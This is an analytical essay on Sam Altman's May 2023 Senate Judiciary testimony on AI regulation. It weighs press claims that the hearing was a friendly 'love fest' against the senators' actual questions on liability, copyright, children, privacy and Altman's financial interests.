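# Was Sam Altman's May 2023 Senate Hearing a "Love Fest"?

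## The hearing and how the press described it

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, testified before the US Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law about how Congress should regulate artificial intelligence. It was his first testimony to Congress. OpenAI had released its chatbot, ChatGPT, less than six months earlier, and a more powerful model, GPT-4, in March. Technology executives had come to expect rough treatment from Congress, but nearly every reporter who covered the session remarked that Altman did not get it. One newsletter called the hearing a "love fest". The description matters because the senators were asking the head of an AI company how the government should control AI companies.

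### The session

Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, introduced the hearing as the first of a series "intended to write the rules of AI", according to the official record (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, 2024). He then played a recorded statement that ChatGPT had written, read in an imitation of his voice by software trained on his Senate speeches.

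Much of what the senators said that morning was about social media. Blumenthal said Congress had "failed to meet the moment" on it, and he named Section 230, the 1996 US law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post, as a mistake not to repeat. Many senators had come to regret the law and arrived wanting to do better with AI, which helps explain why they were so receptive to a chief executive who asked for rules.

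Three witnesses took an oath and gave opening statements, and the senators then questioned them in seven-minute rounds. This left little time to pursue an incomplete answer, whether the senator was friendly or hostile. Thirteen senators attended: nine members of the subcommittee, including its senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, and four others from the full Judiciary Committee, including its chair, Dick Durbin of Illinois. The hearing ran from 10 a.m. until shortly before 1 p.m.

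Altman told the senators that the benefits of the tools OpenAI had released so far "vastly outweigh the risks", but that government intervention would be critical as models grew more powerful. He suggested that the government might license and test models above some threshold of capability.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, argued for what IBM calls precision regulation, which would regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk rather than the technology itself. She also opposed creating a new agency, and Axios highlighted this difference from OpenAI.

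Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University and a long-standing critic of the industry, said nobody could guarantee the safety of current systems and that the big companies' preferred plan amounted to "Trust us". He wanted independent scientists to examine systems before release, and thought the world might eventually need an AI safety body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

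### The source of the label

The phrase "love fest" comes from NextDraft, a daily newsletter by Dave Pell. On 17 May, the day after the hearing, Pell wrote in an item titled *CTRL Altman*: "Compared to most Congressional questioning of tech execs, this was a love fest." The item also linked to a Washington Post report headlined "How OpenAI CEO Sam Altman won over Washington — for now". Searches have found no earlier or more prominent use of the phrase for this hearing, but someone else may have said it first.

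Pell was comparing the hearing with the usual questioning of technology executives, which is rarely friendly. He did not claim that the senators had asked nothing difficult, and he did not mean the comparison as praise. He wrote that Altman had told Congress "what it wanted to hear" and wondered whether Altman had used ChatGPT to work out what that was.

### What the reporters wrote

News reporters mostly made the same observation in milder words. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ChatGPT chief says artificial intelligence should be regulated* (2023), the Associated Press called the senators' questioning "polite", in contrast to the "tough grillings" of the past. The New York Times, in a report that the Deccan Herald republished, called earlier hearings "antagonistic" and wrote that Altman had "a friendly audience". The Verge described "a largely friendly tone" in *Congress hates Big Tech —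 but it still seems optimistic about AI*, reposted by TechYes.

Only Courthouse News ran a headline that suggested tough questioning, *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation*. The article used "grilled" again in its third paragraph, but opened the fourth by calling the mood "cooperative".

Several other reports mixed news with a good deal of interpretation. CNN's Brian Fung wrote in *How the CEO behind ChatGPT won over Congress* that Altman "charmed the socks off Congress" and that senators "heaped praise" on the companies instead of attacking them. VentureBeat reported that nobody had "grilled, probed or interrogated" him the way senators had once gone after Facebook's Mark Zuckerberg, and described a "soft touch". Quartz's *The executive behind ChatGPT called for Congress to regulate AI* concluded that Altman "had won the day". It also cited two other journalists.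 Cristiano Lima of the Washington Post found the session "much less combative" than the congressional debuts of Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Amazon's Jeff Bezos and Twitter's Jack Dorsey, and Issie Lapowsky called the difference from the treatment of social media executives "night and day".

The sharpest phrases came from columnists and newsletter writers. In his newsletter *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells senators he wants to see A.I. licensed*, Fortune's AI editor, Jeremy Kahn (2023), wrote, "Overall, Altman got off easy," but conceded that senators at least seemed aware of many of the harms AI was already doing. In *Can Senate trust OpenAI chief's pledge to work on guardrails?*, Parmy Olson (2023) wrote for Bloomberg Opinion that Senate committees tend to berate technology executives to the point of humiliation, but "Not Sam Altman." A later Gizmodo piece, *Congress gives Sam Altman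 a big kiss*, ranked the hearing among the friendliest "a tech CEO has seen in years".

The press, across genres, agreed about the mood to an unusual degree. But nearly all the writers were comparing the hearing with a handful of hostile ones with social media executives, which had taken place in different circumstances. TIME pointed out that Zuckerberg first appeared before Congress in 2018, when Facebook was more than a decade old and had been through Russian interference and a series of data leaks. Fung likewise noted that OpenAI had yet to suffer a high-profile mishap. Some of the contrast must therefore come from senators having less to be angry about in May 2023, rather than from any special indulgence towards Altman.

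Will Oremus, a Washington Post writer interviewed for On the Media's *How the AI Senate Hearing Missed the Mark*, said the session resembled the low-key hearings that seldom make the news, where independent experts come to educate senators about an issue. The tone was ordinary for a hearing of that kind, but it bothered Oremus that the senators had given the expert's role to Altman, the man building the product.

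Reporters also disagreed about what had won the senators over. The Associated Press attributed the politeness partly to both parties' wish for Altman's expertise, while VentureBeat suspected that he and Montgomery had an easy time because they kept agreeing that AI needed regulation. Durbin called it "historic" that large companies had come to plead for rules. But TIME noted that Zuckerberg had already asked Congress for a more active government role in 2020, and wrote that the difference this time was a receptive audience.

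Some of the warmth in the coverage came from a dinner the evening before the hearing, where Altman demonstrated ChatGPT to about 60 members of the House of Representatives. Many reports combined the two events into one story. After the dinner, Congresswoman Anna Eshoo said there was nothing "menacing" about him, a remark Axios quoted. The dinner also preceded the "laudatory" comments that surprised Sarah Myers West when CNBC interviewed her that week. West is managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. House members' enthusiasm is poor evidence of how thirteen senators behaved the next morning. However, in an article excerpted by the AI Now Institute, West took the "chummy" hearing as a sign of how well private events such as the dinner had worked. Quartz wrote that it was unclear whether the dinner had helped Altman with the Senate.

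Several writers expected the friendly mood to pass. Axios wrote that lawmakers were welcoming Altman, "at least for now", as an entrepreneur who kept the country competitive, but might turn on AI executives as they had on Zuckerberg, particularly if jobs began to disappear in their districts. VentureBeat doubted that later hearings would stay so friendly, and the Washington Post's headline also included the words "for now". When Altman next testified, to the Senate Commerce Committee in May 2025, Fortune (2025) again found "largely friendly and deferential" lawmakers.

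### Three claims in one phrase

People who call the hearing a love fest may mean that the tone was warm, that the questions were soft, or that the warmth helped OpenAI shape its own regulation. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Press coverage is good evidence that the hearing's tone was warm. Reporters who watch many hearings are competent judges of tone, and here they agreed. The details they chose also suggest warmth, such as Senator John Kennedy asking whether Altman might run a new AI regulator himself.

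It is harder to tell from the coverage whether the questions were soft, because senators can be courteous and still ask rigorous questions. TIME reported both a "warm welcome" and "some tough questions", including one about OpenAI's use of copyrighted work to train its models. Axios called Altman's exchange with Senator Lindsey Graham "dicey". Hawley asked Altman, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" He was bluntly proposing a private right of action, which lets individuals sue over a harm without waiting for a government agency to act. A company with millions of users has reason to take that proposal seriously, even if a senator makes it politely.

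The hostility of earlier hearings had not guaranteed scrutiny. TIME wrote that they often resembled "a game of political point scoring", with lawmakers lining up to record sound bites. A better test of softness than the senators' tone is what they asked, what they left out and whether they pressed when an answer fell short. In his newsletter, Kahn listed questions he thought senators should have asked Altman, including why OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4's size and training data.

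Those who say OpenAI benefited usually allege regulatory capture, in which a regulator, or the rules it enforces, comes to serve the industry it is meant to control. Kahn argued that this could happen through licensing, which suits companies that sell access to models on their own servers because they can monitor and restrict use. Developers of open-source models, which anyone may download and alter, could not easily meet such conditions, and Kahn counted them among the biggest competitive threats to OpenAI. Oremus questioned whether "capture" was the right word when senators "just hand you the keys to the regulations".

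Some writers treated the friendly mood as evidence for this charge. Gizmodo described the hearing as a sign that regulators had fallen for a "grift" in which rules would make the market too expensive for newcomers. Last Week in AI's *Decoding the Discussion* reported that many analysts took the friendliness as a sign that capture was likely. Friendliness doesn't establish capture, because senators who like a witness may still ignore his proposals, adopt them but write the details against his interests, or pass no law at all. Fung was more careful and wrote only that Altman "may have maneuvered himself" into a position of influence. Nobody could have known more than that in May 2023, because the outcome depended on what Congress did afterwards.

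Olson argued that Altman could safely tell senators whatever they wished to hear because serious reform would probably never follow. Congress had never passed a federal privacy law, despite years of agreement between the parties that social media did harm. If she was right, OpenAI stood to gain from the absence of rules, which is not the benefit people usually have in mind when they speak of regulatory capture. A hostile hearing might have left the company just as free of rules.

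TIME also noted that European lawmakers appeared to have ignored much of the recent lobbying by Google and Microsoft over the European Union's draft AI Act. Both companies had publicly welcomed regulation while lobbying hard to keep the most powerful AI tools out of the act's strictest provisions.

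## Evidence that the senators went easy on Altman

Senators praised Altman throughout the hearing, often for his character rather than for what he told them. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, Blumenthal began by calling him "very constructive" about the pitfalls of AI. In his closing remarks, Blumenthal complained that many industries tell Congress they favour rules and then object to every actual rule, but said he sensed a "genuine and authentic" willingness to take part here.

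A company can prove that sort of willingness by backing a particular bill, and Altman had not done so. He endorsed labels, audits and licensing in general terms. But Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, asked for his response to her bill to help news organisations negotiate payment from Google and Facebook, and he said he hoped OpenAI's tools could help newsrooms. When she pressed him on compensation, he replied that GPT-4, whose training had ended in 2021, was not a good way to find recent news. He never said whether he supported the bill or whether OpenAI would pay.

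Cory Booker, a New Jersey Democrat, called Altman "a bit of a unicorn" and asked him to explain why OpenAI was a nonprofit. He then interrupted the answer to say he hoped "more of that gets out on the record". Later he said he found Altman's values "so compelling". Fung noticed that Booker kept calling him "Sam" while using the other witnesses' surnames. Booker did go on to ask about an awkward subject, the power of a few large companies.

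Even Marcus, the critic on the panel, told the senators that anyone sitting beside Altman could see he was sincere about his fears. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) later wrote of Altman's support for regulation, "I believed him at the time, but I probably shouldn't have."

Durbin based his praise on the claim that he could not recall large corporations coming before the senators to "plead with us to regulate them". But later in the hearing Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress had failed to deliver on data privacy "even though industry has been asking us to regulate" it. Durbin may have meant only witnesses at hearings, in which case both senators could be right. Still, Coons's remark makes the companies' request look much less unusual, and asking had had few consequences for them because Congress had not acted. Montgomery also told Durbin that IBM had been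 calling for AI regulation for years.

One compliment should probably come off the list. Fung's CNN article ends with Blumenthal warning against rules that help "the big guys" and exclude "responsible good guys such as our representative in this industry right now". The official record has "such as are represented in this industry right now". Justin Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), a rush transcript that Tech Policy Press published on the day of the hearing, has the same wording as the official record. "Our" and "are" can sound alike, and only the video could settle the matter completely. CNN's wording makes Altman one of the good guys whom bad rules might hurt, whereas in the transcripts Blumenthal singles out no company. He was warning that regulation could worsen monopoly, a danger Marcus had just raised.

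### Kennedy and the equity answer

Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms in plain English. He kept interrupting Montgomery with questions such as "Governance by whom?" and "Which rules?" He let Marcus speak more freely, but cut short his third proposal because he wanted to hear from Altman.

Altman wanted a new agency to license AI systems "above a certain scale of capabilities" and to take licences away from companies that broke the rules. He also wanted independent audits and safety tests, including one to check whether a model could copy itself and escape. Kennedy let him finish and asked him to send more information. Altman's answer was clearer than Montgomery's, which explains some of the difference in treatment. But "a certain scale of capabilities" is also vague, and Kennedy did not make him define it, though he had made Montgomery define "transparency".

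Kennedy then asked whether Altman would be qualified to administer the rules. "I love my current job," Altman said, and the room laughed. Kennedy asked whether anyone else would be qualified, and Altman offered to send recommendations. Kennedy didn't offer Altman the job and may have been half joking, but no senator objected when the head of an AI company offered to suggest who might regulate it. Brooke Gladstone, the host of On the Media, compared Kennedy's question to "asking the fox to guard the henhouse".

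Next Kennedy asked whether Altman made a lot of money. Altman said no, he was paid enough for health insurance, and "I have no equity in OpenAI." "Really?" Kennedy asked. Altman said yes. Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent, and Altman replied that he did the work because he loved it. Kennedy's turn ended there, and no senator returned to the subject that morning.

In fact, Altman had an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, a start-up investor that had a stake in OpenAI. The senators had a clue to this connection, because Blumenthal had introduced Altman as Y Combinator's president from 2014 to 2019, a period that included OpenAI's founding. A senator could have asked whether he stood to gain from OpenAI indirectly.

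Marcus complained in 2025 that Altman had not disclosed this interest or his ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, a venture fund that Altman later gave up, according to Marcus under pressure. The second omission is different because the fund invests in other companies, so owning it did not give Altman equity in OpenAI. Still, a senator trying to understand his financial interests would have wanted to know about it.

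Altman faced questions about the omission in May 2026, at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against him and OpenAI. Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman of betraying its charitable mission for personal gain. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, challenged the truthfulness of the Senate answer during cross-examination. According to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026), Altman confirmed he had an indirect interest through Y Combinator. He has repeatedly said he has no direct stake.

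Tim Fernholz of TechCrunch described the exchange in an article republished as Powered by AI's *Who trusts Sam Altman*. Altman admitted he had not mentioned the interest to the Senate, but said people understood "what it means to be a passive owner of many venture funds". Molo asked whether he had thought Kennedy was "a very sophisticated investor". Fernholz thought the Senate answer was technically true, but found it interesting that Altman had volunteered it when he could have sidestepped the question.

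Molo's reply shows the weakness in Altman's explanation. A venture investor might take "no equity" to exclude holdings through a fund, but most people would think it meant Altman had no financial stake in OpenAI's success. Kennedy's surprise suggests he did too. How badly the answer misled him depends partly on the value of Altman's indirect stake, which neither Bloomberg nor The Mendocino Voice reported.

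Altman's lawyers rejected the wider attack on his honesty, filing a brief that called the cross-examination "a parade of unsubstantiated allegations" (Tech Brew, *Altman’s day in court*). The jury then rejected Musk's $150 billion suit (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The jurors found that Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Altman misled the Senate.

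Four days before Altman took the stand, the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to him about his investments and possible conflicts of interest. The letter quoted a complaint that his lack of disclosure had "made it impossible to understand" how he might benefit personally from OpenAI's deals. The senators could have started that inquiry three years earlier, when Altman testified to them under oath.

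### The worst fear

Another missed follow-up came early in the hearing. Blumenthal reminded Altman that he had once called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of AI's effect on jobs, said this was his own biggest nightmare, and asked what Altman's was.

In his answer, Altman discussed jobs but did not name his biggest nightmare. He said GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", that it was good at tasks rather than whole jobs, and that he was optimistic about the work people would do in the future. Blumenthal thanked him and turned to the other witnesses.

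After giving his own view on jobs, Marcus, a fellow witness, said he did not think employment was Altman's worst fear and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is". Blumenthal then asked whether Altman cared to respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", which could happen in many ways, and that if the technology went wrong, "it can go quite wrong".

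Fung quoted that last remark in describing how Altman faced lawmakers' concerns without deflecting. The remark looks less forthcoming in the transcript, because Altman made it only after another witness pointed out that he had not answered. Even then, he did not mention extinction, the subject of the warning Blumenthal had quoted. Blumenthal did not ask what kinds of harm Altman meant, and said he hoped other companies would follow Altman and Montgomery's example.

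Blumenthal had also let an incomplete answer pass just before this. He asked Altman about labels for AI systems, like the nutrition labels on food, that would show how far people could trust a model and "what the ingredients are". Altman called it a great idea and talked about publishing test results and allowing independent audits, but he did not say whether OpenAI would disclose the ingredients, meaning its models' training data. Marcus again raised what Altman had left out, saying that scientists needed to know what went into the systems. He later told Hawley that Altman presumably knew what was in GPT-4's training data, "but the rest of us do not". Hawley moved on without asking Altman about it.

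Will Oremus told On the Media that Altman had sidestepped the issue and that OpenAI did not support this kind of transparency. The exchange about labels supports his first point, because Altman got credit for agreeing with Blumenthal's proposal without having to accept the part that would have been hardest for his company.

### Private meetings

Altman's dinner with about 60 House members the night before the hearing drew the sharpest criticism of his private lobbying. The New York Times' *How Sam Altman Stormed Washington to Set the A.I. Agenda* (2023) described two and a half hours of questions and demonstrations. Altman had ChatGPT write a bill naming a post office after one of the hosts, Representative Ted Lieu, and a speech for the other, Mike Johnson, to introduce it. Emily Bender, a professor of computational linguistics at the University of Washington, told Fung it was "very very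 bad" that a chief executive could "present a magic show to the regulators" just before a hearing on how to regulate his company. She said politicians "must resist the urge to be impressed".

The senators' remarks are better evidence of private influence on the hearing than a dinner for House members. Blumenthal thanked Altman and IBM for meeting with senators "as you have done privately". Booker recalled first sitting down with Altman and said he believed in Altman's values "from our conversations". Near the end of the hearing, Altman asked for more discussion of the risks from future systems. Blumenthal began his reply, "Having talked to you privately, I agree", and Altman broke in, "You know how much I care." Blumenthal said Altman did care, "deeply and intensely".

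At a hearing meant to find out how far the government should trust companies like Altman's, Blumenthal and Booker publicly vouched for him based on conversations that the public could not examine. The problem is their public endorsement, not the private meetings. Senators often meet witnesses before a hearing, which can help them ask better questions, and Montgomery's company had held private meetings too.

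Altman had worked to build relationships with members of Congress before the hearing. He spoke at a breakfast for lawmakers in January 2023 and met the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, in early May. The New York Times reported that he had initiated meetings himself and had discussed AI with at least 100 members of Congress by early June. Some of the best-known contacts came too late to affect the hearing, including a dinner with more than a dozen senators on the evening after it. Blumenthal told the Times that Altman was "so refreshing" because other witnesses brought talking points, while he was "having a conversation". Hawley was more guarded, saying that Altman did seem different but warning against being "too laudatory of his company just yet".

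### Present and future dangers

More broadly, Oremus complained to On the Media that the hearing had focused on speculative dangers, such as an AI that becomes too clever to control, at the expense of harms already under way. He said companies were starting to let unreliable systems make decisions and might replace workers with software that had hidden biases. Talk of a future superintelligence also flattered Altman, who could present his product as immensely powerful and himself as the man trying to make it safe.

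The transcript does not support the claim about focus. Hawley asked about elections and targeted advertising, and Klobuchar about false information on polling places. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, asked about musicians' rights, and Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, about languages other than English. Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, asked how police might use AI predictions and how children used ChatGPT. Kennedy raised the possibility of AI killing everyone, but that was unusual. Near the end, Marcus said "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk", and Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks. He called that appropriate, although he wanted future systems discussed too.

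Oremus's case is stronger on particular harms and remedies. Discrimination in hiring and lending is an obvious danger when companies let software make decisions, but it came up only briefly, when Montgomery mentioned it late in the hearing. Senators asked mostly about the present, but the remedy that attracted most attention, Altman's main proposal of licensing, would have done little about present harms. Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, pointed out that Congress did not need a licensing scheme to make companies label AI-generated images. Altman agreed, and said licensing was "not for what these models are capable of today" but for much more powerful systems.

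Oremus also objected to the choice of witnesses. Members of Google's ethical AI team had warned years earlier about bias and energy use in large language models, in a paper that Google would not let them publish. They were still critics of the industry, but the subcommittee did not invite them. Marcus was also a critic, and he twice supplied the follow-up that Blumenthal had missed, but he testified beside two company executives. Blumenthal did add letters to the record from outside groups and from a member of the Alphabet Workers Union, which represents workers at Google's parent company, but the people who wrote them were not witnesses and could not challenge Altman's answers.

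## Evidence that the hearing was a serious inquiry

It is easy to find both missed follow-ups and tough questions in a three-hour hearing, so a fairer test covers all thirteen senators. The table gives each senator's main subject and most demanding question to Altman, paraphrased from the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record.

| Senator | Main subject | Most demanding question to Altman |
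|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal | Reliability, jobs and privacy | What is your biggest nightmare about AI? |
| Josh Hawley | Elections, manipulation and liability | Why don't we let people sue you? |
| Dick Durbin | Lessons of Section 230 | What does Section 230 teach us about your liability? |
| Marsha Blackburn | Musicians' rights | Will you promise not to train on artists' work without their consent? |
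| Amy Klobuchar | Elections and local news | Do you understand what happens to local news if nobody pays for it? |
| Lindsey Graham | Liability and licensing | If your tool harms me, can I sue you? |
| Chris Coons | Safety testing and democratic values | How do you decide that a model is safe enough to release? |
| John Kennedy | Specific reforms | Which two or three rules would you impose? |
| Mazie Hirono | Harmful content | What licensing scheme could cope with a technology this vast? |
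| Alex Padilla | Languages and cultures | How do you make sure your models serve people who prefer other languages? |
| Jon Ossoff | Scope of a law, policing, privacy and children | How can people withhold their data if you scrape the open web? |
| Cory Booker | Corporate power | Is it dangerous for so few companies to control the leading models? |
| Peter Welch | A new agency | What could go wrong with an agency? |

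Seven of these questions (Hawley's, Durbin's, Blackburn's, Klobuchar's, Graham's, Ossoff's and Booker's) concerned liability, payment, personal data or market power, and an unfavorable law on any of those could cost OpenAI a great deal of money. A few of the others invited easy agreement. Welch, a Vermont Democrat who spoke last in the first round, admitted that his colleagues had already asked everything he wanted to ask. The senators therefore did not avoid difficult subjects, though some pressed much harder than others.

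Several senators had also prepared examples. Klobuchar and her staff had asked ChatGPT for a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it sent voters to a fake address, 1234 Elm Street. She asked Altman what he planned to do about that. He said OpenAI's models refused some requests and its monitoring could catch anyone who generated such tweets in bulk. Hawley brought a month-old research paper on language models that could use the news a group consumed to predict how it would answer surveys. He asked what campaigns or foreign governments might do with such predictions, and Altman called manipulation one of his areas of greatest concern.

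### Artists' consent

Blackburn's questioning was probably the toughest Altman faced that morning. She had tried asking for a song that sounded like the country singer Garth Brooks, and she suspected that OpenAI had trained Jukebox, its experimental music generator, on his songs. Altman began by saying that creators deserved control over how others used their work. She cut in: "How do you compensate the artist?" He said he was coming to that, but his answer was that OpenAI was still asking artists what they wanted.

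She then asked whether he favoured something like SoundExchange, which collects royalties from digital radio and pays them to performers. Altman had not heard of it. "You've got your team behind you," she told him. "Get back to me on that."

Blackburn then asked her best question, which was whether Altman would commit not to train ChatGPT, Jukebox or any other model on artists' copyrighted work without first getting their consent. Altman replied that Jukebox was a research release, not a product. Blackburn brought up Napster, the file-sharing service that she said had cost artists a lot of money, and they discussed that and how little anyone used Jukebox. Altman never answered yes or no. Blackburn's interruptions made the exchange look tough, but she raised so many points in seven minutes that Altman could choose which ones to answer.

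The question was still a good one, as Altman's written answers to senators after the hearing showed. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican who had not attended, asked whether creators would get control over the use of their work in training. Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, said OpenAI did not believe that "anyone's ability to learn from a work should be restricted" as a matter of public policy. He mentioned letting creators opt out, but that would not require their consent first, as Blackburn had asked. Tillis had also asked about works OpenAI had already used, and Altman did not say what would happen to them.

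### Lawsuits and a pause

Graham, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether people could sue OpenAI. He described a mother who complained three times to a social media company that other users were bullying her child on its app. The child killed herself, and Section 230 prevented the family from suing. All three witnesses agreed that the country should not repeat this.

Graham then asked Altman, "if I'm harmed by it, can I sue you?" Altman said this was beyond his legal expertise. Graham asked whether anyone had ever sued OpenAI, and Altman said yes, mostly over "pretty frivolous things". Graham then rephrased his original question. This time Altman said companies needed to bear clear responsibility, and he confirmed that OpenAI was not claiming protection under Section 230.

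Graham got a straight answer by refusing to accept Altman's first reply, although Durbin had already pointed out that Altman made much the same concession on a podcast earlier that year. Graham pressed him again at the end of his turn, when he asked whether AI could let a drone select its own target. Altman said, "I think we shouldn't allow that." Graham asked, "Well, can it be done?" and Altman answered, "Sure."

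The uncomfortable part of this exchange for Altman was about lawsuits. Axios' *Altman enjoys Hill honeymoon phase* (2023) instead calls his proposal for a licensing agency the "dicey" part, which is odd because he and Graham agreed about the agency, and Graham told him he was "on the right track".

Hawley was the most persistent questioner in the second round. He listed harms AI might cause and asked whether the witnesses supported a six-month moratorium, which about 27,000 people had called for in an open letter. Marcus, who had signed it, explained that the letter covered only systems more powerful than GPT-4. Altman thought a pause of fixed length was the wrong approach and preferred audits and safety standards. He also told Hawley that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start in the next six months, one of the few specific facts about the company's plans disclosed that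 morning.

Altman added that OpenAI might one day find something that required a pause, "but we don't see that yet". Hawley immediately asked, "You don't see what yet?" and whether Altman was comfortable with everything the existing technology might do. Altman apologised and said he had meant only that OpenAI had seen no reason to stop training its next model. He did not have to defend this for long. Blumenthal soon compared a pause to "sticking our head in the sand", and Booker said, "Nobody's pausing."

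Hawley distrusted agencies because, he said, industries usually end up controlling them. He proposed a federal private right of action instead. "Can't people sue us?" Altman asked. Hawley replied that no federal law guaranteed a day in court to people harmed by generative AI. Altman thought they could already sue under other laws, and he said clearer laws would definitely be a good thing. He did not say whether he supported Hawley's proposal.

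Marcus resisted more than Altman did, saying lawsuits could take a decade and would mostly make lawyers wealthy. Hawley asked, "Wait, you think it'd be slower than Congress?" and spent most of his remaining time arguing with Marcus. He pressed Altman less here because Marcus objected first, not out of deference.

Axios doubted that Altman would ever accept full legal liability, and his written answers support that doubt. When Durbin asked what a liability law should contain, Altman wrote that AI companies, businesses that build on their models, and users should share responsibility for the choices each controls. He warned that strict liability could lead companies to censor what their models offered, but conceded that lax liability would let them profit at society's expense. He added that courts should consider whether a user had ignored the rules or worked around the safeguards. A company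 could use that as a defence in many of the lawsuits Hawley had in mind.

### Children, data and advertising

Ossoff was calmer than Hawley or Blackburn and arguably got more informative answers from Altman. He asked what a national privacy law should do. Altman said the subject was far outside his expertise, and Ossoff replied, "I'd still like you to weigh in." Altman then said people should have the right to refuse to let companies like his train on their data. Ossoff pointed out that such companies gather data by scraping the open web and asked how that right would work in practice. Altman said he had been speaking about "something a little bit different", the data users type into the system. His answer showed that the right he was offering was much narrower than it had sounded.

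Ossoff then asked about children. Altman said users had to be 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission, but admitted that people got around those rules all the time. Ossoff described how companies that depend on screen time had designed products to hold children's attention. He advised Altman to get "way ahead of this issue", or he and other members of the subcommittee would "look very harshly" on technology that harmed children. Altman said he couldn't agree more. He said OpenAI did not try to maximise engagement, because it did not depend on advertising and was so short of computer chips that it would rather people used its products less.

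The Senate returned to the subject in September 2025, when Hawley chaired a Judiciary subcommittee hearing at which parents testified that chatbots, including ChatGPT, had encouraged their children to harm or kill themselves. Altman had assured Durbin in writing in June 2023 that OpenAI trained its systems to refuse to produce suicidal and self-harm content. Ossoff had warned about the right problem, but his warning did not oblige OpenAI to do anything.

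Booker asked whether OpenAI would ever sell advertising. "I wouldn't say never," Altman replied, though he said he preferred subscriptions. This was more useful than his answer to Hawley, which was only that OpenAI had no advertising business at the time. He told Durbin, also in the present tense, "We do not sell ads". In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. Altman had not ruled out advertising when Booker asked, so the announcement broke no promise to the Senate. But it did remove one of the two reasons Altman had given Ossoff for not worrying about engagement. The other was a shortage of chips, which could not protect children permanently.

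Booker praised Altman, but his main subject was corporate concentration, which he raised in both of his turns. He noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI and Google backed Anthropic, a rival AI company. Altman said that having only a few leading developers carried dangers but would also give the government fewer companies to watch. In the second round Booker asked about the power of a few rich companies to influence Washington. Altman said he had "huge concerns" about that and hoped to put AI in the hands of many people.

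Booker was not satisfied and said he had heard technologists promise democratisation "time and time again". He said this technology seemed likely to leave power with companies that already had too much of it. Altman answered that thousands of businesses could build on OpenAI's models cheaply. This did not address Booker's question about who would control the models, but Booker did not press him and closed with a call for rules.

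Even a good question could work to Altman's advantage. GeekWire's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls for incredible scrutiny of major AI tech companies* (2023) took its headline from his reply to Booker, presenting him as someone demanding oversight. Other senators later examined OpenAI's structure, which Booker had admired, more closely. According to *Senator Blunt Rochester Questions OpenAI CEO Sam Altman During Commerce Hearing*, from her office, Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Delaware Democrat, asked Altman in May 2025 about the company's organisational changes and its commitment to its charter.

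### Harder questions for IBM

The senators did not go easy on Montgomery, as they would have if they had simply been deferring to technology companies. Graham asked all three witnesses whether they wanted a new agency. Altman and Marcus said yes, but Montgomery said she had "some nuances" and wanted to build on existing regulators. "Nope, nope, nope," Graham said. He asked whether companies should need a licence, and when she began to explain IBM's approach, he told her it was "a simple question". He said he could not understand how anyone could oppose an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever". Then he asked Altman why he was so willing to have one.

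Other senators pressed the same point more politely. Coons told Montgomery that existing regulators lacked money and legal powers, and she agreed. Hirono doubted that rules for particular uses would be enough when the same tool could be used to write a joke or commit election fraud. Booker asked Montgomery whether she could at least imagine needing a specialised agency, and she said, "Oh, absolutely." By then she had conceded much of IBM's position. Hawley also brought up IBM's possible layoffs, which he put at 7,800 jobs, and asked how the company would like a $100 billion lawsuit.

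This suggests that senators were warmer to witnesses who agreed with them. Marcus, who attacked the industry but wanted an agency, had an easy time until he disagreed with Hawley about lawsuits, when Hawley kept interrupting him. Altman had his hardest moments when he would not commit to what Blackburn and Hawley wanted. Vague answers also played a part. Kennedy was impatient with Montgomery more because her answers were general than because of her view of agencies, and Graham might have been gentler if she had plainly said no at the start.

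A senator who rewards agreement is not deferring to companies as such, but rewarding agreement is a weak safeguard because a well-prepared executive can find out what senators want and offer it.

### Zuckerberg and Chew

Reporters who found the hearing friendly were often comparing it with Mark Zuckerberg's Senate testimony in April 2018. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, had also testified to a House committee less than two months before Altman's hearing. The three hearings differed in much more than tone.

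| | Zuckerberg, 2018 | Chew, 2023 | Altman, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Misuse of Facebook users' data | Chinese ownership, privacy and harm to children | The rise of ChatGPT |
| Witnesses | One | One | Three |
| Members | 44 | 50 | 13 |
| Time for each member | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 7 minutes, and a second turn for three |
| Length | About 5 hours | 5 hours 22 minutes | 2 hours 54 minutes |

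Zuckerberg came to explain a specific failure. According to the Senate Commerce and Judiciary Committees' *Facebook, Social Media Privacy, and the Use and Abuse of Data* (2019), about 300,000 people had used a quiz app through which the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica obtained information about 87 million Facebook users. John Thune, who chaired the Commerce Committee, reminded Zuckerberg of his own statement that this was a breach of trust.

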